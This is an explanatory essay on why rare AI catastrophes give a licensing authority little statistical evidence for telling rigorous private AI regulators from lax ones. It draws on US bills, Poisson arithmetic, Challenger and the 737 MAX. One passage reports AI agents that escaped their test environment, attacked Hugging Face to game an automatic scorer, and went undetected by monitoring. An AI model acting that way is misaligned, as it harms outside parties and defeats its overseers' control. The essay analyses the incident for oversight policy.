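# Why rare AI catastrophes cannot show which private regulators are rigorous and which are lax

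## Private AI regulators and the outcomes they would be judged on

A private regulator of artificial intelligence (AI) is an organisation outside government that a government approves to check AI developers. American laws and bills call it an independent verification organisation, or IVO. Older industries have long had similar arrangements, in which accounting firms audit companies' books and classification societies inspect ships, while public bodies decide who may do the work. The arrangement is new in AI. California and Connecticut passed laws in 2026 that provide for private regulators, and a bill in the US Congress would require the largest AI developers to hire one.

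The government body that approves private regulators, here called the licensing authority, needs a way to tell rigorous regulators from lax ones. It could judge them by results and withdraw approval from those whose clients cause harm. That may work well for common harms, but some private regulation schemes aim to prevent catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or injure dozens of people or destroy more than a billion dollars' worth of property. Such incidents are so rare that a handful of regulators could have identical records for years, whether they are rigorous or lax. How much the licensing authority could learn from those records depends partly on what the law counts as a result and partly on how often such results occur.

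### The regulatory market

The proposal to judge private AI regulators by results comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who first circulated it in December 2019. The journal version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), starts from two complaints about existing AI governance. Legislatures cannot turn their goals into technical requirements fast enough. Industry standards bodies can, but they end up making choices about values that voters cannot hold them to account for, such as what counts as a fair hiring algorithm.

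Under the proposed system, government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators in each field. Developers must buy regulatory services from one of them, but they can choose which one and can switch. A private regulator can write rules, monitor its clients, fine them if government has authorised it to, and build its own testing technology. Government audits the regulators and can suspend, revoke or attach conditions to their licences if the results are poor.

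In this design, the regulators compete on cost and efficiency, not on how well they protect the public, because the licence is supposed to fix the level of protection. To get and keep a licence, "regulators must demonstrate their regulatory approach achieves outcomes that are mandated by government". If the licensing authority cannot tell a lax regulator from a rigorous one, the lax one can offer a cheaper and less intrusive service and take the rigorous one's clients.

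Hadfield and Clark warn that private regulators might help their clients cheat on government goals, and they want a credible threat of revocation to prevent it. They cite two examples of inadequate government oversight. Credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis had no formal government oversight and were protected from liability for their errors, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of Boeing was underfunded before the 737 MAX crashes. But even a licensing authority with plenty of money and political will could find that the outcomes it wants to examine have not happened yet.

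How serious this is depends on what counts as an outcome. Several of Hadfield and Clark's examples involve frequent events. A government could track accident rates for self-driving cars and work out how much a particular regulator contributed to any excess. It could audit random samples of bank transactions to see how much money laundering gets past each regulator. For frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose ones), they choose a much rarer harm, the use of a model to make biological weapons. They propose having an expert group assess a regulator's adversarial testing rather than counting attacks. The group would decide whether that testing "warrants high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins.

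Hadfield and Clark still describe this as a focus on outcomes, which seems a stretch, because the expert group judges the quality of the regulator's tests. The group is a sensible choice, since nobody would want a licensing authority to wait for attacks. But much of the appeal of the regulatory market is that government can set the goal and leave the methods to competing firms, and when the harm is rare enough, government has to get involved in the methods again.

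### What a regulator can lose its status for

American legislators have picked up parts of this model, and they disagree about how much results should matter.

The federal bill goes furthest. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. Its licensing authority would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out six findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence. Five of them concern the organisation itself:

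- it submitted a misleading or inaccurate plan for its work
- it departed from that plan in a way that materially impairs its work
- it lost its independence from the AI industry
- its methods became obsolete
- it failed in its other duties under the Act

Under the sixth finding, which concerns results, the IVO would lose its licence if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. The exception is if the IVO proves that it reported the weakness and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure came from the developer's refusal to make them and not from any deficiency in its own work.

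This ground applies when mitigation is inadequate, whether or not a catastrophe occurs. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A model could meet that standard and still be involved in a catastrophe through bad luck, or fall far short of it and harm nobody. The Under Secretary could also consider other evidence, since the bill requires an assessment report from the IVO at least every six months and allows extra assessments to check its findings. Still, a catastrophe would be the most visible sign that mitigation had failed, and an Under Secretary would be very unlikely to ignore one.

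The licence matters even more because the bill removes most other ways of punishing a lax regulator. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only if they proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

The bill is some way from becoming law. The House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The sponsors want the bill to prevent a patchwork of state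 rules, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, so passing it could leave less room for existing state measures.

California's law, SB 813, takes nearly the opposite approach. The governor signed it on 9 September 2026, so earlier accounts of the bill's failure are out of date. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's status. Those procedures must take into account departures from appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence.

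The list does not include harm caused by a client's model. The agency could perhaps count such harm under the ground about competence, and nothing in the list forbids additions. But the law does not set the agency up to collect data on harm. The annual reports it requires from IVOs cover methods, governance, funding and changes to their applications. The law also does not require developers to hire an IVO, which removes a central part of Hadfield and Clark's design.

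Connecticut, an intermediate case, created its pilot programme in section 47 of Public Act 26-100, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy, Fire Inspections, Criminal Mischief* (2026). The section replaced a similar pilot in SB 5, a bill from the same session (OLR, 2026). It takes effect on 1 October 2027, and the programme ends on 31 March 2031. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve at most five IVOs. The department must evaluate the programme by 31 December 2028, and a University of Connecticut institute must report to the legislature a month later.

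The Connecticut commissioner may suspend or revoke an IVO's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm that its programme was meant to prevent, and if that harm "reflects a material deficiency" in the programme's methods, standards or processes. Harm alone is therefore not enough, as is also true under the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. But in Connecticut the commissioner must find the deficiency, and even then revocation is optional. Under the federal bill, once the Under Secretary finds that mitigation fell short, the IVO loses its approval unless it can clear itself. When there is little evidence, an IVO is therefore likely to keep its approval in Connecticut, but could lose it under the federal bill if officials read a single catastrophe as proof of poor mitigation.

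Connecticut's pilot also makes regulators harder to compare because each applicant proposes its own list of harms, definition of acceptable risk, metrics, and targets. Five approved regulators could be measured in five different ways. The harms can be ordinary ones, such as data privacy breaches, which would produce more events to count than catastrophes do.

### How many developers, and how many catastrophes

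The FRONTIER Act would require only a "very large frontier developer" to hire an IVO. A company qualifies if it has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, spoke of a focus on "the handful of companies" at the front of the field (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

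There is no official list, but the group probably has between five and ten members. The plausible ones are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and perhaps a few more. The Under Secretary could raise the financial thresholds but not lower them, so the group would grow only if more companies grew large enough to qualify.

Hadfield and Clark say an advantage of their model is that government would oversee "perhaps five or ten regulators" instead of, say, 1,000 companies. That is true in a field with 1,000 companies, and each regulator would also have a hundred or more clients, which would make its record more useful statistically. But if five regulators shared between five and ten developers, each would have only one or two clients, and its record would be hard to separate from theirs. A lax regulator with a careful client could look better than a rigorous regulator with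 a reckless one. Hadfield and Clark themselves doubt that a market of regulators can stay competitive where only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI.

The bill also defines catastrophe. The threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, and to which a frontier model materially contributes. The model must have done one of three things: given help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as loss of property. From here on, "catastrophe" means one incident above this threshold.

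By that definition, there have probably been no AI catastrophes as of December 2026. This estimate is based on the lack of any widely recognised case, not on an official register, and borderline cases are debatable because a model need only contribute materially to the harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, which would produce something closer to a register, developers would have to report critical safety incidents, including actual catastrophic harm, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. From 2028, the Under Secretary would report on these incidents to Congress every year, but the reports would be anonymised and aggregated, so outsiders could not use them to compare regulators.

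No approved private regulator has yet completed a year of supervision under any of these programmes. California has yet to write its criteria, Connecticut's pilot does not open until October 2027, and the federal scheme has not started. The absence of catastrophes so far cannot be used to compare regulators, because their clients have had no time under supervision in which to cause one.

### Rates, exposure and chance

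Statisticians call the denominator of that fraction exposure, meaning the amount of activity during which the event could have happened. In road safety, it might be miles driven. For private regulators, a convenient unit is the regulator-year, which is one regulator overseeing its clients for one year. Connecticut's pilot can produce at most 17.5 regulator-years, from five regulators over three and a half years. Its official evaluation is due after 15 months, when the total can be no more than 6.25.

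The catastrophe rate, λ, is the expected number of catastrophes per year among one regulator's clients. A regulator is rigorous if its λ is low and lax if its λ is high, regardless of how many catastrophes have occurred so far. Nobody can observe λ directly, so a licensing authority has to estimate it from the record of past catastrophes.

The standard tool for this is the Poisson model, which describes how many events to expect when they are rare and independent of one another. If the rate is λ and the exposure is t regulator-years, the average number of catastrophes is λt, and the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

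P(k) = (λt)^k × e^(−λt) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means 1 × 2 × … × k (with 0! equal to 1).

Suppose a road junction averages two serious crashes a year. The formula gives a 14% chance of a year with no crashes, 27% for one, 27% for two, 18% for three, and 14% for four or more. A year with no crashes could easily follow a year with four or more, even if nothing about the road had changed. Someone who compared two junctions on one year of data would often misjudge which was more dangerous, and AI developers are likely to have far fewer catastrophes than junctions have crashes.

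The model assumes that the rate of catastrophes stays constant, which looks doubtful while AI systems become more capable every few months. This assumption is fairly harmless, because if the rate changes from year to year in a way that does not depend on earlier catastrophes, the formula still holds once the sum of the yearly rates replaces λt. The assumption that catastrophes are independent matters more. Several developers might rely on the same flawed safeguard, so that catastrophes come in clusters. An authority learns less from clustered events than from the same number of separate ones, so calculations that assume independence will overstate how informative the record is. One catastrophe could also make others less likely by frightening the whole industry into greater caution, which would leave fewer events to compare.

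Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, and we call it biased if ten tosses give eight or more heads. A fair coin would be wrongly called biased about 5% of the time. The biased coin would be correctly identified only about 17% of the time, so the test has 17% power and misses the bias about five times in six. With 100 tosses and a cut-off of 59 or more heads, the false alarm rate stays near 5% (in fact slightly lower), but the additional data raises the power to about 62%, even though the coin's bias is the same.

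A licensing authority raises a false alarm when it calls a rigorous regulator lax. If its test has low power, it leaves lax regulators in business. It can catch more of them by lowering its cut-off, but it will then also wrongly call more of the rigorous ones lax. The authority needs more events, or a better kind of evidence, to reduce both errors at once.

### The running example

In a hypothetical market, a licensing authority spends four years watching five private regulators with equal exposure. One is lax, with λ = 0.04, or an average of one catastrophe every 25 years. The other four are rigorous, each with λ = 0.01, or an average of one per century. The authority does not know which one is lax.

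The size of this market is realistic enough. Five regulators is Connecticut's cap and the lower end of Hadfield and Clark's guess, and four years is slightly longer than Connecticut's pilot. Equal exposure makes the authority's comparison easier, since real regulators would have clients of very different sizes, and clients who switch regulators would blur the records further. The rates are illustrative, because no data exist from which to estimate them. A reader who expects catastrophes to be more frequent can multiply both rates by the same number, which would also make the comparison easier. The example assumes a large difference in quality, with the lax regulator's clients four times as dangerous as any other regulator's.

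Over the four years, the lax regulator's expected number of catastrophes is 4 × 0.04 = 0.16, and each rigorous regulator's is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. The total for the whole market is 0.32. The fourfold difference in quality therefore produces an expected gap of 0.12 catastrophes between the lax regulator and any one of its rivals, while the difference between two such records has a standard deviation (its typical random variation) of about 0.45. For each regulator, the authority will see no catastrophes, or one, or very occasionally more.

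## What no catastrophe, or one, says about a regulator

After four years, the authority in the running example will most likely have five clean records in front of it. To see how likely this is, set k to 0 in the Poisson formula. The terms (λt)^k and k! then both equal 1, so the chance that a regulator gets through T years without a catastrophe is

P(0) = e^(−λT)

The same result follows from dividing the T years into n short intervals, each with a λT/n chance of a catastrophe. The chance of no catastrophe in any interval is (1 − λT/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λT) as n grows.

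The chance of a clean record is 85% for the lax regulator (λT = 0.16) and 96% for a rigorous one (λT = 0.04). If the authority treats four clean years as a pass, it will pass the lax regulator about six times in seven.

The market as a whole has an expected total of 0.32 catastrophes over four years, and a 73% chance of none. If the authority had approved five lax regulators, the expected total would rise to 5 × 0.16 = 0.8, but there would still be a 45% chance of no catastrophe. With five rigorous regulators, the chance would be 82%. Four years without a catastrophe are therefore less than twice as likely with five rigorous regulators as with five lax ones.

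An early review, such as Connecticut's after 15 months, has even less evidence. If that pilot dealt with catastrophes like these, five lax regulators would have a 78% chance of reaching the review without a catastrophe, compared with 94% for five rigorous regulators.

### The rule of three

These calculations start from a known rate, which a real authority would not have. It would have to work backwards and ask which rates a clean record rules out. No rate above zero is strictly impossible, so statisticians usually settle for ruling out any rate that would have produced at least one event 95% of the time. The borderline rate is the one that leaves a 5% chance of a clean record:

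e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/T

This is the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand proposed it in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In medicine, exposure is usually the number of patients, n, and the 95% upper bound on each patient's risk is about 3/n.

Keyhole surgery was booming when *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) appeared, and some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. The paper applied the rule of three to published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had died or lost a limb because the surgeon had damaged a major blood vessel. The upper bounds on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, with smaller series giving higher bounds. A surgeon with a perfect record could therefore still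 be unable to rule out an unacceptable risk.

We can infer much less from a private regulator's four years without a catastrophe. The upper bound on its rate is 3/4 = 0.75 catastrophes a year, or one every 16 months. That rules out a regulator whose clients cause catastrophes almost every year, but the lax regulator's true rate is only 0.04 a year, about a nineteenth of the bound. Bringing the bound down to 0.04 would take 75 regulator-years without a catastrophe.

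People can easily misread an upper bound as an estimate. A regulator with two clean years has a bound of 1.5, twice that of a regulator with four, because the authority has watched it for half as long. This does not mean it is twice as dangerous. Eypasch and colleagues gave surgeons the same warning about small series.

Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, also complain that the rule is awkward for comparisons, because it has no equally simple version for records that contain events. They suggest estimating the risk as 2/(5n) when nothing has happened, and as the ordinary proportion of events otherwise. In one of their examples, a hospital estimated that 2 in 500 feeding-tube insertions had gone wrong, then changed its procedure and inserted 125 tubes without a known complication. Their formula puts the new risk at 0.0032, below the old 0.004,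 which they take to suggest an improvement.

That is weak evidence, though, because the hospital would have had a 61% chance of 125 insertions without a complication even if the change had done nothing. A more central estimate is more useful to the hospital for planning than a pessimistic bound, but it adds no information about whether the new procedure works.

The formula would not help with private regulators either. If we replace patients with years, it gives 0.1 catastrophes a year for every regulator that has gone four years without a catastrophe, whether lax or rigorous. Any method that uses only the number of catastrophes and the amount of exposure must give the same score to two regulators with clean records of the same length.

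### The Space Shuttle before Challenger

The US space agency, NASA, flew the Space Shuttle 24 times without losing a crew. On 28 January 1986, everyone aboard the Challenger died on the 25th flight. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, and he wrote an appendix to its report about how NASA had judged the danger.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman reports that estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

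The 24 safe flights could hardly settle that argument. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000. The two estimates differed by a factor of a thousand, but the record was only about 1.3 times as probable under the lower one as under the higher. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record could rule out only a risk worse than about 1 in 8.

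The true risk may have been close to that. NASA later recalculated it using what it had learned from 30 years of flights. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, relays a newspaper's report that the chance of disaster was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, reproduce a lower figure of 1 in 12 for the first flight. A model built after two accidents could exaggerate how likely those accidents were. But if the risk really was about 1 in 10, NASA's managers mistook good luck for safety, because the shuttle had an 8% chance of reaching its 25th flight without a loss.

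John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme at the time of the recalculation, thought they could not have known. An estimate by Benjamin and colleagues gives his view some support. It puts the risk just before the Challenger flight at about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown then.

Feynman pointed out that NASA had plenty of warnings short of a catastrophe. Rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets were supposed to stay intact, but on several flights hot gas had eroded them. In one case the erosion was a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, which means the design has failed even though the bridge is still standing.

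Each safe landing made the erosion look more acceptable to officials. Feynman likened this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next". He also found that the criteria for certifying flights tended to become less strict over time, because NASA treated having flown with a problem as a reason to fly with it again. A licensing authority should worry about the same happening to a private regulator. After several quiet years, the regulator or its clients may decide that some checks were unnecessary and drop them, in which case the clean record will have helped raise the catastrophe rate.

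Flying without accidents also did little to make the Shuttle safer. Hamlin (2011) reports in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, and fell substantially only after the accidents had exposed its main causes. According to figures from Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40%.

### How far a record should change the authority's mind

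The comparison between the engineers' and managers' estimates is an example of a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the observed record is under one hypothesis than under another. A likelihood ratio of 1 means that the record is useless for choosing between them. To update an opinion, multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

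Odds of 1 to 1 correspond to a probability of 50%, and odds of 3 to 1 to 75%.

Write λ_L for the lax rate and λ_R for the rigorous rate. After T clean years, the likelihood ratio in favour of rigour is

e^(−λ_R T) / e^(−λ_L T) = e^((λ_L − λ_R)T)

In the running example this is e^(0.03 × 4) = e^0.12, or about 1.13. An authority that began with a 50% belief that a regulator was rigorous should now put it at 53%. (The choice of a prior is a problem of its own, and 50% just keeps the arithmetic simple.)

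The authority in the running example learns even less, because it is trying to work out which one of five regulators is lax. Before the four years begin, each has a 20% chance of being the lax one. There is a 73% chance that all five will have clean records after four years. That result is equally probable whichever regulator is lax, so each would still have a 20% chance.

One catastrophe is much better evidence. The Poisson probability of exactly one is λT × e^(−λT), so the likelihood ratio in favour of laxity is

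(λ_L T × e^(−λ_L T)) / (λ_R T × e^(−λ_R T)) = (λ_L / λ_R) × e^(−(λ_L − λ_R)T)

The ratio of the rates is 4. Multiplying it by the second factor, about 0.89, gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. The table shows how each record changes the estimate of an authority that starts from 50%.

| Record over four years | Probability if lax | Probability if rigorous | Likelihood ratio | Updated chance that the regulator is lax |
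|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 85% | 96% | 1.13 to 1 for rigour | 47% |
| One catastrophe | 14% | 4% | 3.5 to 1 for laxity | 78% |

The likelihood ratio for one catastrophe cannot exceed the ratio of the rates, because the second part of the formula is always below 1. If catastrophes are four times as frequent under lax regulators as under rigorous ones, a single catastrophe cannot favour laxity by more than 4 to 1, however many people it kills. The second part also shrinks as the record gets longer, because years without a catastrophe are evidence of rigour. If a regulator had one catastrophe in 46 years, the two parts would roughly cancel and the record would favour neither hypothesis; if it had one in a longer period, the record would favour rigour.

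A likelihood ratio of 3.5 may sound like enough to act on, but the authority has to consider how many rigorous regulators there are. Suppose it knows that exactly one of the five is lax, and exactly one catastrophe occurs. The lax regulator contributes 0.04 to the yearly expected total and the four rigorous ones contribute 0.01 each, so the chance that the catastrophe fell on the lax regulator is

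0.04 / (0.04 + 4 × 0.01) = 50%

If the authority revoked the licence of whichever regulator had a catastrophe, it would be as likely to remove a rigorous regulator as the lax one. With nine rigorous regulators and one lax one, its chance of removing the lax one would fall to 31%.

The authority still learns something from one catastrophe, since its suspicion that the affected regulator is lax rises from 20% to 50%, and its suspicion of each of the others falls to 12.5%. A second catastrophe at the same regulator would be much stronger evidence of laxity, provided the two had separate causes. But even one catastrophe is unlikely in any given four years. The chance of exactly one across the whole market is 23%, and the chance of two or more is only 4%.

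### What an investigation adds

So far, the authority has only counted catastrophes. It could also investigate how each one happened, in particular whether the regulator had ever tested the safeguard that failed, what the test showed, and what the regulator told its client. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how formal reporting systems in aviation, healthcare and heavy industry feed both reviews of individual cases and aggregate statistics.

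Each finding about the regulator's work has its own likelihood ratio. For example, investigators might find that the regulator had never tested the safeguard that failed in 60% of catastrophes under lax regulators, but in only 10% of those under rigorous ones. These percentages are illustrative, like the rates, but they show how much a good investigation could add. The finding is six times as probable with a lax regulator, so it would raise the authority's estimate of the chance that the regulator was lax from 50% to 86%. If the investigators instead found that the regulator had tested the safeguard, that estimate would fall from 50% to 31%.

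Findings about a regulator's conduct can be stronger evidence than a count of catastrophes, because the ratio of the catastrophe rates does not limit their strength. A forged test report, for example, might be a hundred times as likely to come from a lax regulator as from a rigorous one. Findings about conduct can also clear a regulator that was only unlucky, which a count cannot do. Connecticut's deficiency test and the FRONTIER Act's exception for blameless regulators both allow for such findings, but someone has to reconstruct what the regulator did.

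A harmful act by an AI model is similarly hard to interpret. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says that a bad action does not prove a model has bad aims, and that researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found innocent explanations.

Investigators who know that a disaster followed can also mistake an ordinary omission for negligence, which would make their findings weaker evidence than the percentages above suggest.

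The Boeing 737 MAX shows what an investigation of delegated oversight can reveal. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved companies do part of the certification of their own aircraft, as Boeing did for the MAX. The people who do this checking are less independent than a private AI regulator would be, because they work for the manufacturer. But the FAA had much the same role as a licensing authority, because it had to judge whether others were checking properly.

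The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. The safety record looked reassuring until a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018 and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The Department of Transportation inspector general's audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, acknowledges the FAA's excellent safety record over the years and finds that the FAA and Boeing followed the established certification process for the MAX.

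The inspector general nevertheless found serious weaknesses in the oversight:

- The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the flight control software that contributed to both crashes until after the first one.
- Its guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing aircraft models.
- Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that the employees who did the FAA's work were independent enough.

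The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

*Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA missed the software's flaws during certification work in 2015 and 2016. Someone could in principle have discovered the FAA's poor grasp of the software, or the pressure on Boeing's in-house checkers, years before anyone died. But it was the first crash that gave people a reason to look, and the second came less than five months later.

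The second crash provided less evidence about the general quality of the FAA's oversight than a crash with an unrelated cause would have, because the same software contributed to both crashes. It did provide a lot of evidence about how the FAA and Boeing had responded to the first.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is harsher on the FAA than the inspector general was. It accuses the agency of grossly insufficient oversight and regulatory capture, and argues that two deadly crashes of an aircraft that complied with the rules are clear evidence of a fundamentally flawed system. The crashes alone might not prove that, since a good system will occasionally approve a bad aircraft. The staff's findings about missed opportunities to fix the 737 MAX are stronger evidence.

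Learning this took a slow and expensive inquiry, which lasted 18 months and involved five hearings, two dozen official interviews and about 600,000 pages of records. Catastrophes are too rare for reliable statistics, but they are also rare enough that investigating each one on this scale is practical.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

AI has had one prominent investigation of this kind, though the incident does not appear to have met the threshold for a catastrophe and no approved private regulator was involved. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke out of their test environment and attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, and that OpenAI did not know its agents were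 responsible until about a week later.

Early accounts said the attack was an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems properly. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. A tally would have shown one incident on either account, but a developer that believed the first might only have hidden the answers better, which would not have solved the problem.

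The inquiry was small. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, and METR listed OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes as outside the scope. METR took no payment, but Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the work used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as the attackers.

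A licensing authority would learn little about a private regulator from an inquiry with this scope. The inquiry was designed to explain how the agents behaved, but the authority would also need to know who had checked OpenAI's monitoring and whether they should have spotted the weakness.

About a month before it published its findings, METR had asked for deeper investigations. It proposed letting independent researchers run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

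Access on that scale currently depends on the developer's goodwill. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) argues for a regulator that can force companies to hand over evidence. It cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. The case for forcing disclosure is even stronger when a regulator could lose its licence, because the regulator and its client would both have reasons to hide what the regulator missed.

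### The regulators that nobody investigates

Even an excellent investigation would cover only the regulator that had the catastrophe. In the running example, there is a 50% chance that the lax regulator is one of the other four, and investigators would have no reason to open their files. If the investigation proved that the regulator it covered was rigorous, each of the others would have a 25% chance of being the lax one, compared with 20% at the start, and the authority still would not know which of the four it was.

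A damning investigation of one regulator also cannot show, by itself, that it was laxer than its rivals. The investigation might find that the regulator never tested whether its client's models could escape from their test environment. That deficiency may justify action on its own, but the other four regulators may never have tested for this either. To find out, the authority would have to look for the same gap in all five.

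Feynman did something like this after the Challenger accident. The Shuttle's main engines had worked perfectly on the fatal flight, but he wondered whether investigating them in as much detail as the booster rockets would reveal the same inattention to faults, and it did. Engineers had found cracks in turbine blades, and NASA had loosened its certification rules to allow for them. By contrast, Feynman judged the checking of the flight software to be of the highest quality. An independent group tested the software as a hostile customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious.

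So he distinguished good checking from bad in two parts of the Shuttle that had not caused the accident. An authority could similarly treat one regulator's catastrophe as a reason to inspect them all. It would then compare how the regulators work, using the catastrophe to decide where to look first.

### Catastrophes that would leave nobody to count them

Some philosophers doubt clean records for a more basic reason. If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so people will always find no such event in their own history, however high the risk was. In a 2010 article in *Risk Analysis*, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called these unobservable histories the anthropic shadow and argued that they bias estimates of extinction risk. The EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* page lists the article alongside several replies.

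Turchin (2022) defends the idea in *A Pin and a Balloon*, suggesting that humanity may underestimate the rate of natural global catastrophes for this reason. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the historical record is biased in this way.

Suppose a civilisation faces either a 10% or a 90% chance of extinction over some period, and both are equally likely beforehand. Survivors are nine times as likely to exist if the risk was low, which suggests that they should favour the lower risk by 9 to 1. A believer in the anthropic shadow might object that survival is no evidence about the risk, because anyone alive at the end was bound to observe it. A natural reply is that the survivors' existence was never guaranteed, so they should count it as evidence.

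The reply seems right in this simple case, but the comparison of private regulators hardly depends on it. A catastrophe that kills 50 people or destroys a billion dollars' worth of property leaves almost everyone alive to record it. The shadow could hide only an event large enough to destroy the licensing authority too.

Ordinary survivorship bias is a more practical concern. A regulator might close after a catastrophe, or lose all its clients and merge with a rival. If the authority then compared only the regulators still in business, their records would look cleaner than the industry's real history. The authority can prevent this by keeping the records of every regulator it has ever approved.

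## How many catastrophes a comparison needs

After one catastrophe, the authority in the running example still has only an even chance of picking out the lax regulator. It could wait for more catastrophes and compare each regulator's total. The number it needs depends only on how much more dangerous one regulator is than another, not on how rare catastrophes are.

### Two regulators

Take two regulators with equal exposure, whose clients have caused n catastrophes in total. If the regulators are equally good, each catastrophe was as likely to fall on one as on the other, like the toss of a fair coin. If one regulator's catastrophe rate is r times the other's, each catastrophe falls on the more dangerous one with probability

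p = r / (1 + r)

For a regulator four times as dangerous as its rival, p is 80%.

*Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) derives this result from the Poisson formula for two processes with equal rates, and the same steps work for unequal ones. Let a and b be the two regulators' expected numbers of catastrophes. The chance of k catastrophes at the first and n − k at the second is the product of two Poisson probabilities. The total also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean a + b. Dividing the product by the probability of the total gives the chance of the split once the total is known. The exponentials cancel, which leaves the binomial formula:

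n! / (k! × (n − k)!) × (a / (a + b))^k × (b / (a + b))^(n − k)

The rates now appear only in the fraction a / (a + b), which equals r / (1 + r) when exposure is equal. Once n catastrophes have happened, the comparison doesn't depend on whether they took a year or a century.

To test whether the regulators differ, the authority supposes that they are equally good and works out how often chance would produce a split at least as lopsided as the one it has seen. That probability is the p-value. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if the p-value is at most 5%, which keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%. *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004) traces this test to a 1940 paper by Przyborowski and Wilenski.

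| Split | p-value (one-sided) | Chance of this split if the first regulator is four times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 12.5% | 51% |
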